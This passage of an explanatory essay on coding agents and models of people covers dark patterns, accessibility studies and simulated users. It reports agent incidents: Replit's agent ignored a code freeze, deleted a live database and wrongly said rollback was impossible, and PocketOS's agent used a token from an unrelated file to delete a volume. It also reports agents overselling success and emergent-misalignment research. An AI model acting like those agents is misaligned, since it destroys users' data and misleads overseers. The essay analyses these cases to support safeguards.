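| Monthly income | $300 | $1,050 |

An agent that sees only the last row will choose the ticked box. It exploits the patients' inattention without modelling it, much as Sakana's system could have exploited leftover memory without knowing anything about people. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports experiments in which optimising language models for market success made them misaligned. Those models had learned from human text, but in the clinic's test the sales figures alone give the agent enough information about the patients to exploit them.

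A better measure would remove most of the incentive. The next day, the clinic could ask every buyer whether she wants to pay $3 a month for backups, with "Yes" and "No" buttons of equal size, and count only those who choose "Yes". Both versions would then score about 100. This works only if the agent can't redesign the question, and somebody must first suspect that buyers may not know what they bought.

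An agent that has no model of end users and builds what a developer asks for would probably write fewer appeals to guilt and urgency than today's models, but omit cancel buttons just as often. If it optimises sales to real customers, its lack of a user model does little to protect them. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

### Accessibility guidelines

Accessible software is software that people with disabilities can use. Some rely on a screen reader, which reads a page aloud, while others control the page by voice or with a keyboard alone. Their needs are unusually well documented. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), from the organisation that sets web standards, list separate criteria, some of which software can check automatically.

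Two examples from Mehta and colleagues are that buttons must normally measure at least 24 by 24 pixels, and that a page must declare its language so that a screen reader pronounces it correctly. Another criterion sets a minimum contrast between text and background:

contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

The contrast between two colours is (L₁ + 0.05)/(L₂ + 0.05), where L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Text of ordinary size needs a contrast of at least 4.5. If a clinic's cancel link is a grey with a luminance of 0.32 on a white page, its contrast is 1.05/0.37, or about 2.8, which is too low. An agent can calculate this without knowing that anyone has poor eyesight, because the people who chose the 4.5 threshold already accounted for it. The check would catch a cancel link hidden by low contrast, but not a legible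 one that is three menus deep.

### Ninety websites made with 2026 models

*Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested 90 websites that three coding agents built using GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. The agents made 30 versions each of a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal with charts. The researchers ran three automatic checkers on every site, including after steps such as adding a recipe, because some faults appear only once someone uses the page.

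No site was free of faults, and the average site had 80 faulty elements. Yet 80 of the 90 sites passed every functional test. The most common faults were:

| WCAG criterion | Typical fault | Sites, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Text too pale to read easily | 90 |
| Name, role, value | A button or field that a screen reader can't identify | 58 |
| Information and relationships | Structure that only a sighted person can perceive | 37 |
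| Label in name | A button whose hidden name differs from its visible label | 36 |
| Language of page | No correct declaration of the language | 29 |
| Keyboard | A part of the page that needs a mouse | 22 |
| Non-text content | A chart or image with no description | 21 |

Agents mentioned accessibility at least once in 39 of the 81 runs with readable reasoning, but no agent checked it in any of the 90 runs. So an agent with no model of people might do better on these criteria than today's agents if it had to pass the checkers before finishing.

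Huq and colleagues tested something close to this by rebuilding 24 of the sites with Skills, instruction files that an agent can consult while working. One Skill covered accessibility in general, and the other included scripts that measure contrast. The accessibility score below is 100 minus the average of the percentage of elements with a fault and the percentage of checkable criteria that the site broke.

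| | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score | 88.1 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Elements with too little contrast (%) | 12.5 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Functional correctness (%) | 97.4 | 78.4 | 94.3 |

Both Skills helped, but no site became fully accessible. The general Skill also seriously damaged the sites' functions, especially in the meal planner, where functional correctness fell from 93 to 62.5 per cent. Security hints in SusVibes also reduced functional correctness, though by less. An agent should therefore rerun the functional tests after every accessibility repair, which it can do without knowing anything about users.

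Scripts also seem more dependable than advice. Agents ran accessibility checks in 19 of 24 runs with the contrast Skill, but in only 11 of 24 with the general Skill.

Repairs can also create new barriers. In several runs with the general Skill, agents gave buttons more descriptive hidden names for screen readers but left the visible wording out of those names. If a button displays "Courses" and its hidden name is "Go to catalogue", a person who controls the page by voice may say "click Courses" and get no response. *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (2026) found that a language model's repairs left many faults in place and sometimes added others, such as empty labels. If the agent runs the checkers again, they can detect many of these new faults.

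### What the checkers miss

Automatic checkers mostly apply rules to one element at a time. According to *AccessGuru* (2025), this finds errors of syntax and layout but not errors of meaning. Suppose the clinic's website has a map, and the agent has to add a description for blind patients. Either of these would satisfy a rule that every image needs one:

```
<img src="map.png" alt="map">

<img src="map.png" alt="The entrance is on Mill Street, up two steps.
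                        The bell is to the left of the door.">
```

Only the second helps a blind patient find the door. To write it, the agent needs to know what she would want from the map, and the picture may not show the steps or the bell. Mehta and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with forms. The guidelines require a form to describe errors in words, but a rule-based checker can't determine whether a message such as "Invalid input" explains anything.

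A usability test finds such problems by having people try to use the software. The researcher gives them tasks, watches where they get stuck, and often asks them to think aloud. Huq and colleagues did this with three blind testers, who used two versions of each of the three sites. The results for the versions built without a Skill were:

| Site | Faulty elements found by the checkers | Problems reported by each tester |
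|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 6 | 4, 2, 3 |
| Meal planner | 15 | 10, 7, 5 |
| Travel journal | 25 | 2, 2, 3 |

The travel journal had the most faulty elements but the fewest reported problems. One likely reason is that pale text, the most common fault across the 90 sites, doesn't bother someone who can't see the screen. Three testers are too few to estimate how common any problem is, and they couldn't report the problems a person with low vision would have had. But their results suggest that a checker's count is a poor guide to how hard a site is to use. On the versions built with the general Skill, the testers reported 32 problems, down from 38.

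A usability test could also expose the ticked box. The clinic could ask ten patients to set up the diary and then ask each whether she is now paying for anything. If four answer wrongly, the domain assumption K is false, even though the code passes every test.

### Simulated users

Usability tests are slow and cost money. Huq and colleagues paid each tester $60 for a 90-minute session. Some researchers have therefore tried using language models as participants. *UXAgent* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first generates personas, such as a retired man who rarely shops online. A language model then plays each persona and uses the real website through a connected browser. The system can produce thousands of these simulated users. A second paper on the system, *UXAgent* (2025), says researchers can watch recordings of what the simulated users did and interview them afterwards.

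The system is intended to let researchers try out the design of a usability study before they recruit real people. Five usability researchers who evaluated it praised the idea but had concerns about using language models in such studies. Their opinions don't show how closely the simulated users match real ones, and the wider evidence is limited. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) notes that most research of this kind covers a single task, buying a product, on a single shopping site. It also criticises earlier simulations for reading a page's HTML instead of looking at the page.

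A simulated patient that reads the code is a particular problem with deceptive designs, because it is unlikely to overlook what real patients overlook. In the clinic's HTML, the word "checked" is as easy to read as any other, and a pale grey link looks the same as a black one unless the reader works out the colours.

Language models fall for deceptive designs, but not necessarily for the same reasons as people. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), agents that met a single deceptive design fell for it 41 per cent of the time on average, and changes to the HTML, which most people never look at, could affect the result.

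Other researchers use models to find faults in pages. *UXBench* (2026) tests whether models that have used a page in a browser can report problems such as hidden consequences, and whether the reports are good enough to guide a repair. Mehta and colleagues trained a small model on about 10,000 generated pages to recognise 19 kinds of fault, five of them deceptive designs. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed faults and false alarms, rose from 36 to 84 per cent. But another model had inserted the faults in those pages, so the trained model may do worse on faults that arise naturally.

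A simulated user is a model of humans, so pairing one with a human-blind coding agent brings back, as a separate component, the knowledge that the agent's designers left out. How much of that knowledge reaches the agent depends on the feedback it receives. If a developer turns the simulated patients' complaints into precise instructions, the agent learns very little about people. If the agent can submit thousands of versions of a page and receive a score for each, it gradually learns what people notice and what they miss. When the score is sales, the agent can practise deceiving simulated patients before real patients see its pages.

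The clinic could reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts and scoring whether the simulated patients understood what they were buying. But the simulation can reveal only misunderstandings that simulated and real patients share, so the clinic would still need to watch some real patients use the screen.

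## The production database deleted by Replit's agent

A coding agent can harm people before its software is finished, because it runs commands as well as writing code. The clinic's 3 a.m. reminders were an invented example, but in July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the business of Jason Lemkin, an investor in software start-ups. Replit's customers describe an application in ordinary language and host it on the same platform.

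### What Lemkin and Replit reported

According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin spent about 100 hours with the agent on what he called "a commercial grade app" and posted about his progress on X. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a Fast Company article that describes the task as building a front end, the part that users see, for a database of business contacts. After nine days, Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code, meaning to make no more changes.

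Most of the details of what followed come from SaaStr, the website of Lemkin's company. According to the site, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but it kept making changes. When some of its database queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. He wrote on X that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database", called this unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund (SFist, 2025). He also acknowledged the complaint about the freeze. But the claims about the number of warnings, the number of records and the empty queries come only from Lemkin's side.

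According to Fortune (2025), the agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data with a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback included database changes. Lemkin got his data back. Fortune reports that he recovered it manually, while Fast Company credits Replit. Masad said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

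SaaStr accuses the agent of lying and trying to hide what it had done. SaaStr also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which could explain the wrong answer without any intent to deceive.

When Lemkin asked why, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. This is poor evidence of what happened inside it, because a language model asked to explain a disaster tends to answer as a person would. The answer does suggest that the model had learned a good deal about how people see such events, but neither that knowledge nor an instruction in plain English prevented the deletion.

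Replit's main change was to give each application separate databases for development and production. By default, the agent can reach only the development one. The company also improved rollback, let the agent read Replit's documentation, and added a mode in which users can plan with the agent without it changing anything. By 2026, Replit's *Data recovery* described a way to restore a production database to an earlier point, up to seven days back on one of its paid plans. SaaStr welcomed most of these changes but didn't think they truly enforced a freeze.

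### The same command on two databases

Suppose a developer keeps a full copy of a contacts database for testing. Here is the same command, sent first to the copy and then to the live database:

```
psql "$TEST_DATABASE" -c "DELETE FROM contacts"
psql "$LIVE_DATABASE" -c "DELETE FROM contacts"
```

If each holds 1,206 contacts, both commands print "DELETE 1206". After the first, the developer needs a minute to make a new copy, but the second may stop a business from working, because people depend on those records.

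Testing the command cannot reveal this difference. Running it on the copy only confirms that it deletes every contact, as it would in the live database. In requirements engineering terms, the command is safe under the domain assumption that nobody relies on the data at that address, and neither the command nor its output shows whether this is true.

A label can supply the missing fact. If every live database is marked "production", an agent with no model of people can refuse to delete anything with that mark. But people can mislabel databases. SaaStr admits that Lemkin's team never imagined that the preview and live versions of their application shared a single database. A correct label can also become wrong if a database goes live without anyone changing it. This could happen if a company lends a trial version of its booking system to a shop, and the shop starts taking real orders.

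### PocketOS and Amazon's Kiro

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database dates the loss of PocketOS's production database to 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, where developers test changes before release.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane writes that the agent found mismatched login details and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It looked for a token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but its hosting company, Railway, accepted it for every kind of request. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold both the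 live database and its backups.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, gives the same account of the token and the request. It adds that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee had already explained this difference to another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April. Railway has since recovered PocketOS's data and extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

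Crane writes that every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab says tokens with narrower permissions were available, but concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, it didn't know which environment the volume belonged to. Looking up the volume's number might have helped, but knowing how much drivers mind losing a booking wouldn't have. Abdelwahab writes that agents have "no real sense of blast radius", meaning how much an action can damage. That may be true, but this case doesn't show whether the agent would have gone ahead if it had known the data was live.

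The other case is disputed. In 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud business had suffered a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to The Standard's summary, Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says that the story relied on four unnamed people and that Amazon never published its internal report.

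Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the interruption affected one service, which displays customers' cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. It said no customers had contacted it about the problem and denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected its cloud services. In a fuller version of the reply, quoted by The Decoder, the company said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, according to a company statement in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

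Outsiders can't determine which account of Kiro's role is right. But Amazon's explanation, that anyone with those permissions could have made the same mistake, is a reason to limit what an agent can do instead of relying on its judgement. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to production.

### How often agents ask first

Incidents that make the news don't show how agents usually behave. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, April 2026, updated September 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. More than 45 per cent of the agents' actions were shell commands, which can do almost anything the developer's account can. About 1.6 per cent used programs that contact other machines, such as curl, which PocketOS's agent used to send its deletion request.

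Claude Code, which produced about 69 per cent of the sessions, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns (a turn is one request and the agent's response). Users interrupted it or pushed back in 50.2 per cent of their prompts.

Most turns probably don't call for a question, so the first figure is less alarming than it sounds. Half of the turns last less than about 20 seconds, and the most common specific request is to explain existing code. The study doesn't count the turns that involved a risky action, or separate questions about consequences from questions about taste. In its published example of a clarifying question, the agent asks which way of working the developer prefers. An agent that often asks such questions could still delete a live database without checking.

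The pushback came from developers, who told the agent that it had changed the wrong file or that the program still crashed. The end users weren't in the conversation, so a driver whose booking disappeared couldn't object. The figure is therefore better evidence of how well agents understand developers than of whether they consider anyone else. It is also approximate, because a language model labelled the prompts, and its labels for pushback matched the researchers' in only 79 of 100 test cases.

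Baumann and colleagues also scanned the code before and after each commit, a saved set of changes, with Semgrep, a tool that looks for known risky patterns. They compared three kinds of commit:

| Who wrote the code | Vulnerabilities introduced per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| People only | 0.12 |
| People and agent | 0.15 |
| Agent, at least 99% of lines | 0.47 |

The rate for commits written almost entirely by agents was about 3.8 times the rate for commits written by people. But developers chose which work to give to agents, so the commits may have differed in other ways, such as the type of program they were part of.

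A third of all the findings were violations of a single rule, which says that automatic build scripts should name an exact version of any outside code they use. A version label is unsafe because the code's owner can later attach it to different code. An agent can follow this rule without knowing who might be hurt, so breaking it isn't good evidence that the agent was unaware of consequences. The study doesn't give the rule's share of findings for each kind of commit, so its effect on the comparison is unknown.

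The developers were early adopters of one logging tool, and about 16 per cent of the sessions came from the toolmaker's own project. Even so, the results are a reason not to count on an agent to stop and ask. An agent's report on its own work isn't a dependable substitute either. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of their data by Transluce, a research group, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8 per cent of sessions.

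### Limits that the agent cannot talk itself past

Lemkin's warnings and PocketOS's project rules were written instructions to a model, and nothing in either system blocked the command. Crane concludes that the limits have to be built into the services that carry out an agent's requests. Engineers already have several ways to do this, and none of them requires the agent to have a model of users.

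Separate environments are the most basic safeguard. If the agent works on a copy and has no route to the live system, a mistaken deletion destroys only the copy. PocketOS already had separate environments, but its token worked in both, so they protected the live data only as long as the agent didn't find the token. Separation also ends when users publish an update, and Replit warns them that some database changes need careful planning to avoid downtime or data loss at that point.

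Narrow permissions would have stopped the PocketOS deletion even after the agent found the token. The token's job required two operations, adding and removing web addresses, and the server could have refused everything else. Permissions can also enforce a freeze. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, this command stops the agent's account from changing the contacts:

```
REVOKE INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, TRUNCATE ON contacts FROM agent;
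```

The database then rejects a deletion no matter how the agent interprets its instructions. This works only if the agent's account isn't an administrator and doesn't own the table, since an owner can remove the whole table or restore its own permissions. To freeze the code as well, the developer can make the files read-only.

Some work does require changing live data, so it helps if the change is reversible. Let f be an operation on a database and x the database's contents beforehand. The operation is reversible if there is another operation, undo, such that

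undo(f(x)) = x for every x

Ordinary deletion fails this test. A table of 1,206 contacts and a table of five both end up empty, so the empty table doesn't show what to restore. A soft delete only marks the records as deleted and hides them, and undo removes the marks. An agent can check this by running the soft delete and then the undo on a copy, and comparing the result with the original. However, the data stays in storage for a while after someone has asked the program to delete it, which matters if a patient wants her file erased.

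Backups protect against irreversible operations, as long as the agent can't delete them too. PocketOS's backups were in the volume that the agent deleted, so Crane at first had to restore from a three-month-old copy. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Backups are safer with a different password, held by people or programs the agent can't reach, and preferably with a different hosting company. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes a case without AI in which a $124 billion fund would have lost all the data it stored with Google if it hadn't kept a backup with a third party. Google's own copies in another region didn't protect the data. Before an agent starts work, a developer can check that it can't delete backups by trying to delete a dummy one with every token on the agent's machine.

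People can also review a change before it takes effect. Railway lets customers collect several changes and inspect them together before applying any. Developers seem to use such moments to step in. In *SWE-chat*, the step in which an agent finishes planning and begins to act made up 0.1 per cent of all actions, but 14.7 per cent of the last actions before a user interrupted. A reviewer would be less likely to approve a deletion by mistake if the request read "delete the volume that received 900 bookings this week" instead of "delete volume 3d2c42fb". An agent with no model of people could produce the more informative request by counting recent changes to the data.

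Staged release limits the damage a faulty new version can do. Developers first give the new version to a small share of users and extend it to more only if its error rate stays similar to the old version's. Suppose a service has 40,000 users and a new version fails for one in 50 of them. Releasing it to 1 per cent of users instead of everyone reduces the number affected from about 800 to about eight, and a monitoring program can restore the old version automatically.

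In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in a week, one of which kept millions of customers from paying or accessing their accounts for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* that the company held a mandatory meeting about its recent outages. Amazon said only one incident involved AI tools and that AI-written code hadn't caused it. Releasing a change to 1 per cent of customers first means a faulty one can be stopped before it reaches the rest, whatever caused the fault.

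Staged release works poorly for rare faults because the first group of users may include nobody affected, just as a small sample of the clinic's appointments could include no patient with the no_sms flag. It also works only for faults that the monitoring program can detect. A page that shows one patient's file to another produces no error message at any stage, as with many of the applications with missing access rules.

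### What an undo leaves behind

Restoring a database doesn't undo what people did while the data was missing or wrong. On the Saturday after PocketOS lost its bookings, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

Other actions leave different kinds of harm:

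| Action | Best available remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Send a text message to the wrong person | Send an apology | The person has read it |
| Publish private files | Take them down | Someone may have copied them |
| Charge a customer twice | Refund the money | Her rent payment failed in the meantime |
| Change the doses in a hospital's records | Restore the old doses | A nurse has given the wrong one |

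An agent with no model of end users can still treat some actions differently if a developer lists the functions that send messages, move money, publish files or control equipment, and requires a person's approval for each. But the list might not include changing a medication dose, since in the code that is an ordinary change to a number in a table.

The right settings for these safeguards also depend on how people use the data. If a school's timetable were deleted in July, the loss might go unnoticed until September, too late for Railway's 48 hours or Replit's seven days of history to help. The agent can apply whatever period it is given, but someone who knows when people use the data has to choose it.

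Outages are the hardest to deal with, because almost any work on a live system can cause one. Suppose an agent has to restart a hospital's database and chooses 4 a.m., when the logs show the fewest people using it. The restart takes six minutes and loses no data, but during that time a doctor treating an unconscious patient can't see that he is allergic to penicillin. In the logs, her search looks the same as a clerk's search for a phone number, and the quietest hour may be when the few searches are the most urgent. The hospital could keep a second, read-only copy running during every restart, and the agent could check that it works before starting. But the agent couldn't tell from the logs alone that avoiding a six-minute outage at 4 a.m. is worth the cost of a second copy.

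## Whether a coding model can be kept from learning about people

It isn't clear that anyone can build a coding agent that programs well but has no model of people. AlphaDev had no such model, but it wrote only very short routines. The agents that can port a large program or build a website learned from human writing. To make one of these agents without a model of people, developers would have to keep knowledge of people out of its training, or remove that knowledge afterwards, while preserving its ability to program.

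### Traces of people in code

*Thoughts on Human Models* warns that even tasks that seem to have nothing to do with people leak some information about why people set them. Abstract puzzles, for instance, contain information about their designers. Ordinary code leaks much more. Suppose the addiction clinic's reminder program contains these lines:

```
# No texts after 9 pm, patients complained
if now.hour < 21 and not patient.no_sms:
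    send_text(patient.phone, reminder)
```

The comment states a fact about people, and the names show that the program deals with patients and phones. Before using the code for training, a developer could delete the comment and replace the names:

```
if a.b < 21 and not c.d:
    e(c.f, g)
```

The program still contains the number 21. From thousands of such programs, a model could learn that some functions rarely run late in the evening, which is weak evidence that people sleep. A minimum age of 18 or a limit of five wrong passwords also provides weak evidence about people.

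Replacing the names also makes the model less useful. If it had seen only the second version, it couldn't act on the request "don't text patients who have opted out", because it would never have learned which parts of a program involve texts or patients. Somebody would have to restate the request in terms of c.d and e. Developers lose more of the code's meaning as they remove more references to people.

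### The debate between Garrabrant and Shah

In 2021, Garrabrant discussed the case for avoiding human models with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Shah suggested rating how much a system models people on a scale from 0 to 10. He thought the rating would depend mainly on the task the system is built for, and much less on whether people or machines provide the feedback. A physics system could learn little about people even if people supervised its training, while a sales system would have to learn a lot.

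During the conversation, Shah came to agree with Garrabrant that a system gets much more information about people when supervisors judge how it reached its results as well as the results themselves. He guessed that this might multiply the information in a physics system by ten, a figure he admitted making up, but add only about 1 per cent in a sales system. In programming, an agent that learns only from whether its code passes tests gets feedback on results, while one that learns from reviewers' comments also finds out what reviewers like.

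Shah doubted that developers could produce general scientific reasoning without human data. He accepted that narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can do without it. But he thought a general system without such data would need something like evolution to discover how to reason, and that learning from people would usually be the best approach because it is so much easier. DeepMind has taken this approach with its programming systems, since AlphaDev's successors use language models, which are trained on human writing.

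He also thought that keeping a system ignorant of people would protect them only up to a point. A system somewhat more capable than people might be safer if it knew nothing about them. But a vastly more capable system with its own goals might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about people, and it could do so quickly.

Garrabrant's main argument, which he said the 2019 paper had left out, was about oversight. He thought that after 20 years of work, researchers might be able to tell whether a very capable system was thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system that thinks about people was trying to help or manipulate them. If the system isn't supposed to think about people, its overseers only have to make the easier distinction.

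He conceded that a system that works out its own way of reasoning might be hard for people to understand, which is also dangerous. He wasn't sure which danger was greater. But few researchers were working on systems without human models, and no existing plan satisfied him, so he wanted researchers to pursue both approaches. Shah agreed that it was worth steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, but he wouldn't have put resources into avoiding human models, because he thought a plan based on human oversight was at least a hundred times more likely to work.

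Garrabrant's distinction is harder to make in programming than in physics. When one program starts another, programmers call them parent and child, and "kill the child" is an ordinary instruction to stop the second program. An overseer who finds a representation of "child" inside a coding model has to work out whether it refers to a program or a person.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that teaching a language model to write insecure code could make it hostile to people. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on a small set of 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw.

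According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news report on the later version of the study published in *Nature*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, meaning answers contrary to its intended purpose, to about 20 per cent of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave none. When a user said she was fed up with her husband, the fine-tuned model suggested hiring a hitman. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) quotes another answer: "Humans should be enslaved by AI."

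Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* reports a rate of 50 per cent for GPT-4.1, a newer model. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialised in programming. These rates depend heavily on the questions, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original set had only eight.

Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it didn't arise when the examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational. To see why this matters, consider a line that searches the clinic's database:

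```
query = "SELECT * FROM visits WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

An attacker can type database commands instead of a name, and the database may run them. In the main experiment, the user would simply ask for a search function and get a line of code with this flaw. In the educational version, the user would ask for a flawed example to show a class. The model would learn to write the same line in both cases, so the code alone can't explain the hostility.

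One interpretation is that the model had learned to associate hidden flaws with people who mean harm, and demonstrations of flaws with teachers. But the control's result may have a simpler explanation. A model that writes insecure code on request is following instructions, which it already did, so the training had less to change. Neither explains by itself why the answers about husbands and slavery changed.

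### Competing explanations

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into features, many of which people can interpret. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning, then picked out the ten features, from about 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled misalignment.

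The strongest feature was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human text, including malicious ones, and that training on insecure code strengthens the characters who would write such code, along with their other behaviour.

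*Re-Emergent Misalignment* has a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. This can't be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues found similar misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

Some of the tendency seems to come from pretraining, when a model first learns from a huge amount of text. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the researchers recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question, before any narrow fine-tuning. This activity predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how harmful the answers would be after fine-tuning. It did so even when recorded from the pretrained model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions.

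Li and colleagues dispute the idea that the model takes on a new character. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 prompts from real chatbot users. For each prompt, they measured the distance between the original model's representation of it and the average representation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, answers tended to be less harmful when this distance was greater, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 (−1 would mean that harm always fell as distance rose). Distance made no difference when they instead told a model to play an evil character.

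The form of the training data mattered too. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, and misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average. They also used cosine similarity to compare the internal changes that different data sets caused in one model. Changes in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and unrelated changes have a similarity of 0. The similarity was 0.77 for medical and financial advice but −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. If all misalignment came from the same evil character, these changes should have been more alike.

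These results weaken the explanation based on characters, but they don't break the connection between code and people. Li and colleagues measured distance in representations that the models had learned mostly from human text, so code and questions about people lie in the same space. A language model also scored the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately with human judges' scores (about 0.6).

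### What a model trained only on code might do

None of these experiments shows what would happen to a model that had learned only from code. Even Qwen2.5-Coder can answer questions in ordinary language, so it must have learned from more than programs. A model that had never learned English couldn't answer a question about a husband, kindly or with hostility.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a test in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They trained a small model from scratch on sequences of artificial symbols, with no human text. The sequences belonged to different subjects and tasks, and every task had two possible answers. In one task, for example, the model could give either the last or first step of a sequence.

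They trained the model to give the first type of answer for every combination of subject and task, then retrained it to give the other type for just one combination. It began giving the other type elsewhere, especially on similar tasks. The change spread further when the retrained task was one the model had learned well. So a narrow lesson can spread in a model that knows nothing about people. But calling one type of answer "misaligned" was only a convention, since neither was worse for anyone.

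A model trained only on code would probably generalise in a similar way. After learning to write insecure database searches, it might also leave out checks on file names or passwords. That would be bad for the clinic's patients, but the model has no obvious way to acquire hostility towards them from flawed database code. If it can't, a blind agent would avoid one danger of today's models, which can learn bad programming and bad attitudes together.

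That danger seems limited with ordinary training data. Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code in different proportions, and a mix with 75 per cent insecure code caused only mild misalignment. With health advice, 25 per cent bad advice was enough to cause misalignment.

### ToM-SWE: adding a model of the developer

Some researchers are trying to give coding agents a better model of people. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent that models the developer. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want and believe.

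The coding agent can consult its partner at any point in a job. The partner searches records of earlier sessions, works out what the developer probably wants, and sends back suggestions. After each session it updates its memory, which has three levels: the full conversations, an analysis of each session, and an overall profile of the developer's preferences.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 500 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard collection of real software problems, but replaced the detailed descriptions with vague requests. A language model played the developer, using one of 15 profiles based on real sessions. Some of these simulated developers would answer only one question at a time. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding model, the results were:

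| Agent | Tasks solved (%) | Developer's satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 18.1 | 2.57 |
| Coding agent with partner | 59.7 | 3.62 |

The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, 57.4 and 13.5 per cent, but the gain is large either way. On another benchmark, with vague requests but no earlier sessions, the partner raised the share of tasks solved from 51.9 to 63.4 per cent.

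Letting the coding agent search the old conversations itself worked less well. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it reduced the share of solved tasks from 18.7 to 14.4 per cent. Interpreting the developer seems to be a separate skill, and a cheap model can supply some of it. With GPT-5 nano as the partner, at about two cents a session, the system solved 38 of 100 sampled tasks.

In a three-week trial, 17 professional developers used the system for their own work. They accepted 74.1 per cent of its 174 suggestions and partly accepted another 12.1 per cent. The trial shows that developers liked the suggestions, but it doesn't show that their software improved, because there was no control group and the researchers didn't collect the code. The benchmark gains may also overstate the benefit, because the researchers deliberately left out of the tests information that a developer might normally include.

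One result bears directly on Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about systems that learn what their inspectors like. When the coding agent had a partner, the rate at which simulated developers were highly satisfied with a failed attempt rose from 8.8 to 21.5 per cent. Zhou and colleagues count this as a benefit. They examined 44 such cases and concluded that the agent hadn't misled the simulated developers, who were rewarding careful investigation and clear communication. But a real developer who is pleased with a failed repair may release it.

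The partner models the developer, not the end user. At the clinic, it would detect the lock-screen problem only if the developer had mentioned it or if its language model already contained information about such problems.

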